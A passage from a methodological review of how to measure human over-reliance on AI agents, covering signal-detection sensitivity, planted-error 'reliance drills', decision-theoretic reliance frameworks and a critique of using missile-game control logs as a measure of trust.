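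The rule compares chances, so a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. If a player leaves a missile to an agent that hits 95% of such missiles and the agent misses, the player was unlucky. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) credit Fok and Weld with naming these two ways of judging reliance. "Outcome-graded" reliance depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, and "strategy-graded" reliance depends on whether the person or the AI was expected to perform better.

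The two can give different results for Ben. If the agent's errors had looked exactly like its sound actions, each correction would have had a 20% chance of targeting an error. It would have gained 0.2 points on average and lost 0.25, so Ben would have scored slightly higher by never stepping in (80 points instead of 79). In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that if nobody can detect the errors in advice, the best policy is to follow whichever party is better on average.

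Ada's results suggest that Ada, at least, could see the errors. To find out whether Ben could have seen them too, a researcher can play back recordings of the session while Ben has no other task to do, and ask Ben which aims are wrong. If Ben can pick out most of the errors, inattention or misplaced confidence becomes a likely explanation. If not, the display or the task needs to change.

### What *d′* adds

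The missed-error rate and the needless-correction rate have to go together, because a person who takes over constantly misses nothing. The sensitivity *d′* ("d-prime") combines them:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors corrected) − *z*(share of sound actions corrected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 2.5% becomes −1.96. Ada's *d′* is 1.28 − (−1.96), or about 3.2. Ben corrected 20% of the errors and 20% of the sound actions, so his *d′* is 0.

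The measure, *d′*, comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. In this model, each aim gives the player an impression of how wrong it looks, and the player steps in when that impression passes a threshold. The impressions vary, forming one bell curve for sound aims and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Ben's *d′* is zero, so his curves coincide.

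A player's threshold for stepping in is separate from *d′*. Players with a *d′* of about 1.7 could correct 50% of errors and 5% of sound actions, or 80% and 20%, or 95% and 48%. They tell errors from sound actions equally well but differ in how readily they step in. A player with a high *d′* can therefore still over-rely by setting the threshold too high, so it is best to report both rates with *d′*.

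In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations seem to have shifted people's threshold for accepting AI advice. The explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on acceptance didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, accepting both kinds more often raises the overall share of appropriate decisions even when people get no better at spotting errors.

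When someone catches every error or makes no needless corrections, *z* becomes infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of corrections and 1 to each total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### Which errors count

Some errors appear too late for anyone to fix. Suppose that 8 of Ben's 16 missed errors became visible only when the missile was about to land. Those 8 should be excluded from both the missed errors and the total, which leaves 8 missed errors out of 12, or 67%.

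To decide which errors to keep, a researcher can compare the time between the first visible sign of the error and the last useful shot with the time that player usually needs to aim by hand. The aiming time can come from the unaided session, with some allowance for noticing the error and reacting. The researcher should also exclude errors that the agent fixes within a fraction of a second and moments when the player was already steering.

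A strict cut-off discards information, since players can fix many errors only some of the time. An alternative is to weight each missed error by the player's chance of success. If Ben had a 50% chance of hitting each of the 16 targets, he lost about 8 hits by missing the errors, before subtracting any losses the extra corrections would have caused.

### Planting errors

A good agent makes few errors on its own, and different users encounter different ones. The experimenter can make the agent commit planted errors at known moments, so that every user faces the same test.

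Planting more errors makes the estimate of each person's catch rate more precise. If someone misses half of all errors, the standard error of their measured rate is 25 percentage points with 4 planted errors, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. Ada caught 18 of 20, which is compatible with a true catch rate between about 70% and 97%. A few errors per person are enough to estimate a large group's average, but not to decide which individuals over-rely.

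However, planting many errors makes the agent less accurate, so the experiment no longer measures people's reliance on the original agent. Suppose the agent makes 5 errors in 100 actions by itself and the experimenter adds 15. It is then right 80% of the time instead of 95%, and people have good reason to watch it more closely. To add 15 errors while raising the error rate only from 5% to 6%, the experimenter needs 1,500 actions, which take 25 minutes in the missile game at its fastest setting of one missile per second.

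The first planted error is especially informative because people haven't yet adjusted to the others, so the number who missed it is worth reporting separately.

Experimenters need to choose how visible the assistant's mistakes are as carefully as how often they occur. Hunter and colleagues advise against mistakes that are too obvious, but want them to be significant enough to reveal over-reliance. Where no clear threshold exists, they suggest a range of severities. With the 45-pixel explosion of the first missile experiment, an aim 50 pixels off misses narrowly and looks almost right, while an aim 200 pixels off is plainly wrong. Leaving the 200-pixel error uncorrected is much stronger evidence of over-reliance. A separate group can watch recordings solely to look for errors. If they spot 95% of the large errors and 30% of the small ones, a player who misses a small one may simply have been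 unable to see it.

Planted errors should come at irregular intervals, so that people can't predict them, and far enough apart for the wariness after one to fade before the next. Placing some errors early and some late shows whether people check less over time. Pairing each planted error with a similarly difficult moment when the agent is right helps make the two rates comparable.

### When people stop checking

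The best-known evidence that the pattern of errors matters comes from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, either stayed constant at a high or low level or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

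After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. People could evidently see the failures, but they probably looked less often when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability was constant.

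A test for this kind of over-reliance therefore needs long sessions and a competing task. Daronnat's missile game had neither, since sessions lasted at most four and a half minutes and players had to watch the crosshair to fire.

Other findings fit the idea that complacency requires competing tasks. In an earlier experiment, people monitored simulated air traffic for conflicts between aircraft, and the results didn't support the hypothesis that a computer aid would make them less alert or less efficient at detecting conflicts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also links complacency to competing tasks. It adds that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

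Still, poor detection during several simultaneous tasks does not by itself show over-reliance. Someone who checks the gauges less often may steer better, and any loss of that benefit should count against stepping in. The single-task result is too generous a baseline because it leaves out this trade-off. A fairer baseline is how many malfunctions people detect when they monitor the system by hand while also doing the other two tasks. If they detect more that way, and their performance on the other tasks does not fall enough to cancel the gain, their reliance on the automation was excessive.

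### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose that ordinary workplaces run *reliance drills*, in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output and checks whether its staff notice. They compare the drills to phishing simulations, where companies send their own employees fake scam emails.

In their main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a small but medically important mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the email system blocks it and the doctor is flagged as potentially over-reliant.

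At that frequency, drills provide little information about any one doctor. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a working day would meet one planted mistake about every four weeks, or roughly 12 a year. If the doctor missed half of them, the standard error of the measured miss rate would still be about 14 percentage points after a year. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning and moving to a training course only if the problem persists. This is sensible because a single failure could easily be due to chance.

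A drill also measures only missed errors. A doctor who rejected every draft would always pass, so the organisation should also track how often each doctor changes drafts that were fine. Part of Hunter and colleagues' definition of over-reliance is that the doctor would have written a correct email alone, and a failed drill doesn't prove that.

The proposed trial of the method includes an unaided comparison. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions within an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI assistance, and a third would have the same assistance plus drills, which are one or two planted mistakes followed by feedback. The researchers would count the questions that more students got right alone than with AI, and see whether the drills reduced that number. If the drill group did worse overall than the ordinary AI group, the drills might have made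 students too sceptical.

Hunter and colleagues suggest saving effort by instructing the AI model to produce the mistakes itself. In their demonstration, they told GPT-4o mini to give a false answer to a question about a heart sound and to make the explanation as convincing as possible. Such errors are harder to catch than most natural ones, so a person who falls for them might still catch the mistakes that the system makes in normal use.

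Drills in live work can cause harm. Drills are most realistic when they are unannounced and happen during normal work, and safest in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people are under time pressure, decisions are irreversible or there are few fail-safes. They rule out live drills in nuclear command and control. In hospitals, a manager could time drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors could have the right to suspend a drill.

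Most physical shared control is unsuitable for live drills by these standards. An email can be held on a server, but a car that steers towards the kerb is dangerous before anyone knows whether the driver has noticed. Passengers and pedestrians also haven't agreed to take part. Such tests are better run in a simulator, or on a closed track with a second person ready to intervene.

Even harmless drills can have side effects. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good output, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose. Staff could also agree to drills in advance without knowing when they will happen.

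### Paired rates from research on advice

The clear moment of decision in studies of AI advice allows a stricter definition of over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. From this they calculate two rates:

*relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that the person changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

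*relative self-reliance* = correct first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 gives the rate of over-reliance. The calculation leaves out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason.

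In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

| | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 28.13% |
| Advice with highlighting | 38.87% | 69.45% | 30.55% |

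The first and last columns suggest that people could hardly tell wrong advice from right, although the researchers take the 71.87% as a sign that they could. Without highlighting, people switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right (*d′* of about 0.04). They kept their correct answers mainly because they seldom changed any answer. With highlighting, *d′* rises to about 0.23, which is still very low.

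Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Their formula for when this happens covers only half of the requirement. Let *CA* be the number of wrong first answers that met correct advice, and *IA* the number of correct first answers that met wrong advice. The condition in the paper is

*self-reliance* × *IA* > (1 − *AI reliance*) × *CA*

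This means that people beat the AI. To beat their own unaided score as well, they also need

*AI reliance* × *CA* > (1 − *self-reliance*) × *IA*

The group without highlighting met the first condition but not the second. Its accuracy with advice was 53.94%, above the AI's 50% but below the group's 55.50% before advice, though that drop was not significant.

Reporting only one of the two rates can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more good advice with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features (higher relative AI reliance), but they also accepted more bad advice than with no explanation (lower relative self-reliance).

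The names of these outcomes also vary. A table in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows that one scheme's "correct AI reliance" is another's "beneficial over-reliance". The review finds limited research on whether the competing measures are valid across domains. It is therefore safest to publish the formula along with the name.

### Relying too much or on the wrong things

Guo and colleagues separate two reasons for poor results: following the AI too much or too little overall, and failing to tell its good advice from its bad. They compare a person's actual score with three others:

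- The *rational baseline* is the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone.
- The *rational benchmark* is the best expected score from choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case, using all the available information.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person did.

The two losses are then

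*reliance loss* = (*rational benchmark* − *mis-reliant benchmark*) / (*rational benchmark* − *rational baseline*)

*discrimination loss* = (*mis-reliant benchmark* − *actual score*) / (*rational benchmark* − *rational baseline*)

Guo and colleagues measure how often people follow the AI, counting only cases where the person and the AI recommend different things. A player who lets the agent aim hasn't recommended anything, so a version for shared control could use the share of all targets left to the agent. For Ada and Ben, the baseline is then the agent's 80 points, and the benchmark is 95, the score for correcting all 20 errors and nothing else. A third user, Cam, also scores below 80 alone but corrects the agent only 8 times, always on errors.

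| | Corrections | Actual score | Best score with that many corrections | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 | 93 | 95 | 0% | 13% |
| Ben | 20 | 79 | 95 | 0% | 107% |
| Cam | 8 | 86 | 86 | 60% | 0% |

Ben leaves the right number of targets to the agent but picks the wrong ones. His loss is more than 100% because he scores lower than the agent alone. Cam recognises errors but steps in too rarely. Telling Cam how often the agent fails might help, while Ben needs a display that makes errors easier to see. Guo and colleagues would call only Cam over-reliant, because they define over-reliance by the overall level of reliance. Judged target by target, Ben over-relied 16 times and stepped in needlessly 16 times.

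Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with AI help, and suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake reviews that even perfect choices about when to follow it would have been only marginally better than always following it.

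The size of the discrimination loss depends on how the researcher estimates the benchmark. When every case is unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, and the simplest calculation uses whichever choice turned out better. No real person could choose with that hindsight, so the benchmark is too high and people seem worse at telling good advice from bad than they are. Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held. The 95 points in the example also depend on hindsight. In the missile game, grouping missiles by speed and height would give a more realistic benchmark.

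The framework is also hard to apply to blended control because it assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet cover continuous choices, where the result can lie between the two.

### Replacing the missing first answer

Both frameworks depend on what the person would have done without the AI. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume, in the published version of their paper, that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. In continuous control, people make no such separate prediction. Researchers studying software work can sometimes run both alternatives on copies of the same files, but they can't test both on the same falling missile.

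Making players aim before they see the agent's aim would change the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already answered are mentally prepared and may cling to their first answer, which could explain why so few in their experiment switched to correct advice. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the third that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, supports the concern. People predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately. Collecting a first answer can therefore reduce the over-reliance the researcher wants to measure.

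One substitute is a short probe in which the agent switches off for a few seconds, with a clear signal, and the player aims by hand. Probes have one advantage over a full unaided session, which is that the player starts from watching, as they would when deciding to take over. But a 20-minute session with one probe per minute yields only 20 attempts. If the player hits 64% of them, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. More frequent probes would keep players alert and practiced, so they would no longer behave like people who can leave the agent alone for long stretches.

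A researcher could also freeze the game, hide the agent's crosshair and ask the player to click where they would aim. The click gives a real first answer for that moment, which lets the researcher calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates. But clicking on a frozen screen is easier than steering under pressure, so the click probably overstates how well the player could have aimed alone during play.

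Schemmer and colleagues suggest another option: a model of the person, built from tasks that people completed without AI. For the missile game, this could be a regression that predicts the player's chance of hitting a missile from its speed, its height and the number of others on the screen. The researcher can fit it to the unaided rounds and then apply it to every missile that the player left to the agent. In the following invented example, stepping in costs 0.05 hits:

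| Missiles left to the agent | Agent's chance | Player's chance | Player's chance minus cost | Hits lost to over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 slow | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 30 medium | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20 fast | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

The player lost 6 hits by leaving the slow missiles to the agent, but was right to leave it the others. The averages don't show this, because over all 90 missiles the player would hit 70% alone, the same as the agent.

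The model needs testing on unaided rounds that the researcher didn't use to fit it. Its errors also bias the result towards over-reliance, because the last column counts only cases in which the player seems better than the agent. Even if the two are equally good at everything and stepping in has no drawbacks, random errors will make the player look better on some missiles, and the researcher will find over-reliance where none exists. Using a few broad groups of missiles reduces this bias. To see how much remains, the researcher can simulate a player exactly as good as the agent and run the same calculation on the simulated data.

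## Why these numbers are not a measure of trust

Control time and corrections record what people do with an agent. Many researchers would also like to use them to infer how much people trust it, because surveys have drawbacks. Players have to stop playing to rate an agent, and one rating after several minutes can't show how trust rose and fell during that time. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, call surveys disruptive and static for these reasons. A log takes none of the player's attention and covers every second. If logs revealed trust, software could detect that a player was becoming complacent and respond before anything went wrong.

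Some results suggest that behaviour can indicate trust. Jafari Meimandi, Bolton and Beling (2024), in *Action Over Words*, predicted people's trust in AI partners from how they played Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, and report that this worked about as well as questionnaires. In the first missile experiment, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11 after every round. Daronnat and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.80 between that rating and manual control time, so players who steered less tended to report more trust. Trust was less closely related to reported workload (−0.73) and to the share of missiles destroyed (0.61).

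### The correlation shrinks

Daronnat also asked about trust in the three later experiments, and the correlation with control time was much weaker.

| Experiment | What differed between sessions | Control time and trust | Recall and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How reliable and predictable the agent was | −0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2 | The type of error the agent made | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Which part of the screen was hidden | −0.31 | −0.08 |
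| 4 | Aiming agent, visual aid or both | −0.16 | 0.26 |

The likely reason is that the first experiment's agents ranged from very poor to perfect. Players gave the errorless Epsilon an average of 10.61 out of 11, Alpha 7.82, Gamma 6.28, and Beta and Delta about 2.2 each. This order is almost exactly the reverse of the order by control time, and the ordinary correlation across the five agents' averages is −0.98. A good agent needs little correcting and earns high ratings, so its quality affects both numbers. But a researcher who wants to infer trust from a log needs to know whether a player who steers less than others *with the same agent* also trusts it more.

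The agents in the second experiment were much more alike. Their average trust ratings ranged only from 44 to 64, apparently out of 100, and their control times from 10 to 15 seconds. Some of that steering also had little to do with trust, because players had to take over when an agent stopped moving, whatever they thought of it.

The fourth correlation is hard to interpret. The p-values in the same table imply about 1,080 ratings, which is what 180 people would give in three sessions of two rounds. One of those sessions had a visual aid but no aiming agent, so players did all the steering themselves.

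Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that trust and dependence are only weakly correlated when the machine stays the same. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of such studies, found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. It also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

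An earlier version of the review, Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), lists 25 correlations between trust and dependence. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15. Squaring that average suggests that trust accounts for about 2% of the differences in how much people depend on automation. The highest correlation came from a study of six people.

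### A regression that looks too good

Daronnat and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the trust ratings in the first experiment. Their best model combined control time, three performance scores, difficulty, workload, age and gender, and had a reported adjusted R² of 0.915, where 1 is a perfect fit. This would be strong evidence that trust can be inferred from the log if their results for single predictors were not very odd.

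| Single predictor | Rank correlation with trust | Reported adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.08 | 0.686 |
| Gender | −0.02 | 0.626 |
| Difficulty | −0.08 | 0.575 |
| Workload | −0.73 | 0.357 |
| Control time | −0.80 | 0.082 |

In an ordinary regression with one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation. Rank correlations differ a little from ordinary ones, but control time should still have an R² of roughly 0.6, and age an R² close to zero.

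The pattern suggests that the models had no intercept. This is an inference from the published numbers, but they fit it closely. An ordinary regression predicts trust as *c* + *b* · *predictor*, and its R² shows how much better this is than predicting the average rating for everyone. If the model leaves out the intercept *c*, statistical software often compares it with predicting zero for everyone instead:

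*R² from the average* = 1 − Σ(*rating* − *prediction*)² / Σ(*rating* − *average rating*)²

*R² from zero* = 1 − Σ(*rating* − *prediction*)² / Σ*rating*²

R² from zero compares a model with predicting a rating of zero for every player, which is a poor prediction on a scale that starts at 1. Predicting the average rating of 5.8 for everyone would already give an R² from zero of about 0.70. Multiplying each player's age by 0.21 would do nearly as well, because the players were aged 19 to 38, with an average of 27, and the result is a reasonable middling rating for most of them. A line through zero puts control time at a disadvantage, because it predicts a rating of zero for players who never steer, and those players gave the highest ratings.

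A column labelled "mean square error" provides more evidence. Among the models with a single predictor, its values are highest where R² is highest, but error should fall as R² rises. Multiplying each value by the number of predictors and dividing by R² gives about 21,760 in nearly every row, which matches the sum of all 450 squared ratings, estimated from the agents' averages and margins of error. The column therefore seems to show explained variation per predictor, with R² measured from zero.

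The best model still fits well when R² is measured from the average, at about 0.72, and an intercept would probably have raised that somewhat. However, knowing only which of the five agents a player was rating would give an R² of about 0.74, so the model may have learned little more than how good each agent was. It also needs a workload questionnaire, which removes much of the advantage of not having to ask players for ratings.

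The same figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation within each agent. Let *x* be control time and *y* trust. For a line through zero, the explained variation is (Σ*xy*)² / Σ*x*². This is 1,830 in the results, and Σ*x*² is about 175,000 based on the averages and margins, so Σ*xy* is about 17,900. If every player had matched the agent's average on both measures, Σ*xy* would be about 20,800. The difference of −2,900 comes from variation around those averages. Dividing it by its largest possible size, about 8,400, gives a correlation of −0.35.

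This estimate assumes that the models had no intercept, and it mixes differences between players with differences between easy and hard rounds. Still, it is much closer to the −0.25 and −0.31 of the next two experiments than to −0.80, so the relationship between control time and trust may have been weak all along.

### When players can't see the screen

In Daronnat's third experiment, the agent stayed the same, but the game hid part of the screen for half of each round. Depending on the session, it hid the top (where missiles appear), the bottom, or parts of both behind drifting clouds. In the "darkness" session, it hid everything except a small area around the crosshair.

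Daronnat expected these obstructions to reduce trust. The 96 players rated the agent from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| View | Control time | Trust | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24.01 s | 3.49 | 0.77 |
| Clouds | 23.71 s | 3.83 | 0.74 |
| Darkness | 22.51 s | 4.11 | 0.72 |
| Top hidden | 25.13 s | 3.90 | 0.79 |
| Bottom hidden | 22.34 s | 3.64 | 0.72 |

Players in darkness steered for 1.5 seconds less than players with a clear view and reported more trust, even though the agent was no better and they destroyed fewer missiles. They may have relied on the agent because they saw only the area around the crosshair and couldn't check whether a more urgent missile was falling elsewhere. They could have taken control of the crosshair to search the screen, but that would have taken time and meant giving up the agent's aim.

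The players' comments fit this explanation. Three people sorted the comments on each obstruction, and for darkness they marked 213 passages as describing more reliance on the agent and 27 as describing less. For the hidden top half, they marked 108 and 72. Daronnat also froze the game partway through and asked players how many missiles were on the screen. Their guesses varied most in darkness, although the difference from the cloud session wasn't statistically significant.

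Trust ratings were higher in all four obstructed sessions than in the clear session with the agent. But the clear session always came first, so players may just have grown more comfortable with the agent over time. Comparisons among the four obstructions are safer because Daronnat varied their order.

In those comparisons, trust also did not change in step with control time. Players steered for almost the same time in darkness as with the bottom hidden, but trusted the agent significantly more in darkness (p = 0.001). With the top hidden they steered for 2.8 seconds longer than with the bottom hidden, yet Daronnat found no significant difference in trust. (The thesis gives p < 0.0001 for the steering difference, but its t-value of 2.38 corresponds to about 0.02.) The session with the least steering had the lowest trust rating of the four, when it should have had the highest if control time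 measured distrust.

The differences are all small, partly because both measures cover the whole round and the screen was clear for half of it. Nobody played in darkness without the agent, so the data are not enough to support Daronnat's description of the players' behaviour in darkness as complacent.

Reliance might also have increased trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to be able to trust it. A player who has to follow the agent in the dark might rate it more highly for that reason. A correlation between reliance and trust can't show which came first.

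### Other reasons to rely on an agent

Self-confidence is the best-studied alternative. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, which they could use or replace with manual control. A model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. The main finding, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, is that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand. In the missile game, a poor shot who considers the agent mediocre might therefore control the crosshair less than an excellent shot who considers the agent good.

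Trust and self-confidence alone don't account for the high percentages. Lee modelled each person from trial to trial and included a constant bias for each one, which corresponded to their general attitude towards automation. Some people used the controllers more than others did at the same levels of trust and self-confidence.

Patton tested the idea again with about 150 students, who dispatched trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. The students could switch on an alert that signaled when a truck was full. Those who never used it trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it both times they had the choice trusted it no more than those who used it once. Self-confidence was highest among students who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it both times. Self-confidence minus trust separated the three groups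 most clearly.

But the students gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit their choice. In Patton's second experiment, fifty people looked for a hostile ship among 5 to 20 ships, with an optional aid. Use of the aid had a correlation of 0.25 with trust and 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence, and neither was statistically significant. Some participants trusted the aid and had little confidence in themselves, but still never switched it on.

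People can also rely on a machine because their workload is too high to do every task themselves. In the ship experiment, people used the aid in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20, but the effect was not significant in a test across all four levels of difficulty. In a third experiment, Patton changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was, and perceived workload influenced use of the aid.

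**The order of sessions** also affects how much people use an assistant. The students who had dispatched trucks by hand before trying the alert used it more often afterwards than those who began with it. The gap between self-confidence and trust was almost identical in the two groups (1.00 and 1.03 points), so it can't explain the difference. Daronnat's first two experiments always began with the unaided session, which may have made players more willing to use the agents without making them trust the agents more.

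**Habit and effort** affect these numbers when switching control takes work. Patton describes research in which people given several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In another study, participants who had trained for seven hours switched levels more often than newcomers, partly because switching had become easier for them. An awkward takeover button could similarly make a distrustful person look trusting. So could an instruction to correct only serious errors, which would reduce corrections from the start.

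Chancey and Handley propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust affects dependence on a machine only if people face an obvious choice and risk something by depending on it. A player in the missile game can take over at any time but risks only a lower score. In a real car, control time might therefore be more closely related to trust than it is in the game, but this would need to be tested.

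### Trusting and correcting, distrusting and relying

In several cases in the missile experiments, players corrected agents very differently but reported similar trust in them. In the first experiment, players gave Beta and Delta almost the same rating (2.16 and 2.17) but steered for 3.5 seconds longer with Delta. Delta's errors were unpredictable, so players probably had to work harder to undo them.

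In the fourth experiment, players who saw the missiles' paths corrected the agent 12.92 times, compared with 8.72 times for players who saw numbers ranking the targets. Yet the first group's trust rating was slightly higher, at 4.67 against 4.45, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The paths may have helped players see what needed correcting. People can correct an agent often and still trust it if they know its weaknesses and find it useful anyway. For example, a player who has learned that Alpha always aims a little too high and to the right might adjust every shot and still be glad of the help.

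The opposite combination, low trust and few corrections, is likely when the alternatives are worse. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about getting help with electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI systems even though they doubted their accuracy. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

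The interviews can't show how common this is, because they covered only eight students, who described their own habits. But they suggest that making an AI system more or less trustworthy may not change how much people use it. If these students rely on AI because it is private and always available, a warning about its errors might lower their trust without changing their behaviour. A log would record the unchanged reliance but not the drop in trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the same limit in records of chatbot conversations, which document what users write next but mostly not what they believe.

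### Combining behaviour with other signals

A defender of behavioural measures could reply that control time still helps to predict trust when other signals supply what it lacks. Rindfuss and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that examined satellite data for signs of troop movements. They could accept its conclusions or check the data themselves, and they also had a separate task, choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph. Each person worked with four versions of the system on four different days. The versions were correct either 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language.

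The task paused every 45 seconds so that participants could rate their trust in the system on a slider, and this produced 2,304 ratings. During the task, sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and two kinds of brain signal. The researchers also logged behaviour such as how often participants checked the system's conclusions and how often they disagreed. A statistical procedure selected an average of 320 predictors from about 680 candidates.

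To test the model, Rindfuss and colleagues held back one of the six trials in every session. The model accounted for 64% of the variation in the ratings from those trials, with a typical error of 13% of the scale. This is more convincing than the missile regression because the researchers hadn't used those ratings to build the model.

However, the model had been trained on the same person's other five trials with the same system on the same day. Some participants gave steadily high ratings and others steadily low ones, so a model that can identify the person can predict a good deal without detecting any change in trust. A useful comparison would predict each rating from that person's average in the session's other trials. The model was also least accurate for participants whose trust varied widely, for whom continuous measurement would be most valuable.

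When the researchers held back all of a person's data instead, the predictions got worse, which they attribute to large differences between individuals. The method can't yet replace questionnaires for new users because it first needs ratings from each of them. Some of its 16 candidate "embedded measures" also aren't behaviour, such as the session number, the system's style of language and the participants' own rating of how much they had relied on the system. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate trust from workload in measures of how people divided their attention. Someone who spends longer on the map may trust the system or may just be busy with the map.

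The AI partners in Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' cooking game differed in how well they played, so a model could predict trust by identifying the good partners. The first missile experiment raised the same concern. To rule this out, researchers would have to test whether the model can still distinguish trusting from distrusting players when they all have the same partner.

### What to collect alongside the logs

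Since the log can't replace a trust rating, a study that makes claims about trust has to collect one. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust. The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, with statements on whether the system is, for example, dependable, deceptive or reliable. Daronnat used seven of its statements in the second experiment and a single one, "I can trust the agent", in the first and third.

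A single statement is often good enough for frequent use. Rindfuss and colleagues gave participants the full checklist after each six-minute trial and found that it agreed well with the slider (adjusted R² of 0.72). A sensible compromise is one question after each round and the full checklist after each session. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of generative AI, also describes McGrath and colleagues' three-item version. Its scores varied with how trustworthy a system was and predicted people's intention to rely on it, which is not the same as relying on it.

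Researchers who ask about trust should specify what people are trusting the agent to do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of chatbots, found that trust in the system's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people followed it, and the effect was modest. A player might think an agent means well and still expect it to miss. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by asking for a forecast, such as "How many of the next ten missiles would the agent hit without your help?" They can then compare the answer with the agent's measured reliability.

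Other questions and recordings can help to explain why someone relied on the agent:

| What to collect | When | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of one's own hits without the agent | Before each session | Reliance due to low self-confidence |
| Workload questionnaire | After each session | Reliance due to having too much to do |
| Reasons for a few takeovers and non-takeovers | Afterwards, with a replay | Habit, enjoyment, awkward controls, misunderstood instructions |
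| Eye movements | Throughout | Whether an idle player was watching |

It is better to ask for the forecasts before people decide how much to use the agent, so that they can't adjust their answers to match what they did. Asking for both in hits also makes them directly comparable. When analysing them, a researcher should enter trust and self-confidence as separate predictors:

*reliance* = *c* + *b*₁ · *trust* + *b*₂ · *self-confidence*

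Using only the difference between trust and self-confidence assumes that *b*₂ = −*b*₁, so that a point of self-confidence reduces reliance exactly as much as a point of trust increases it. That may be roughly true, but it can be tested with the data.

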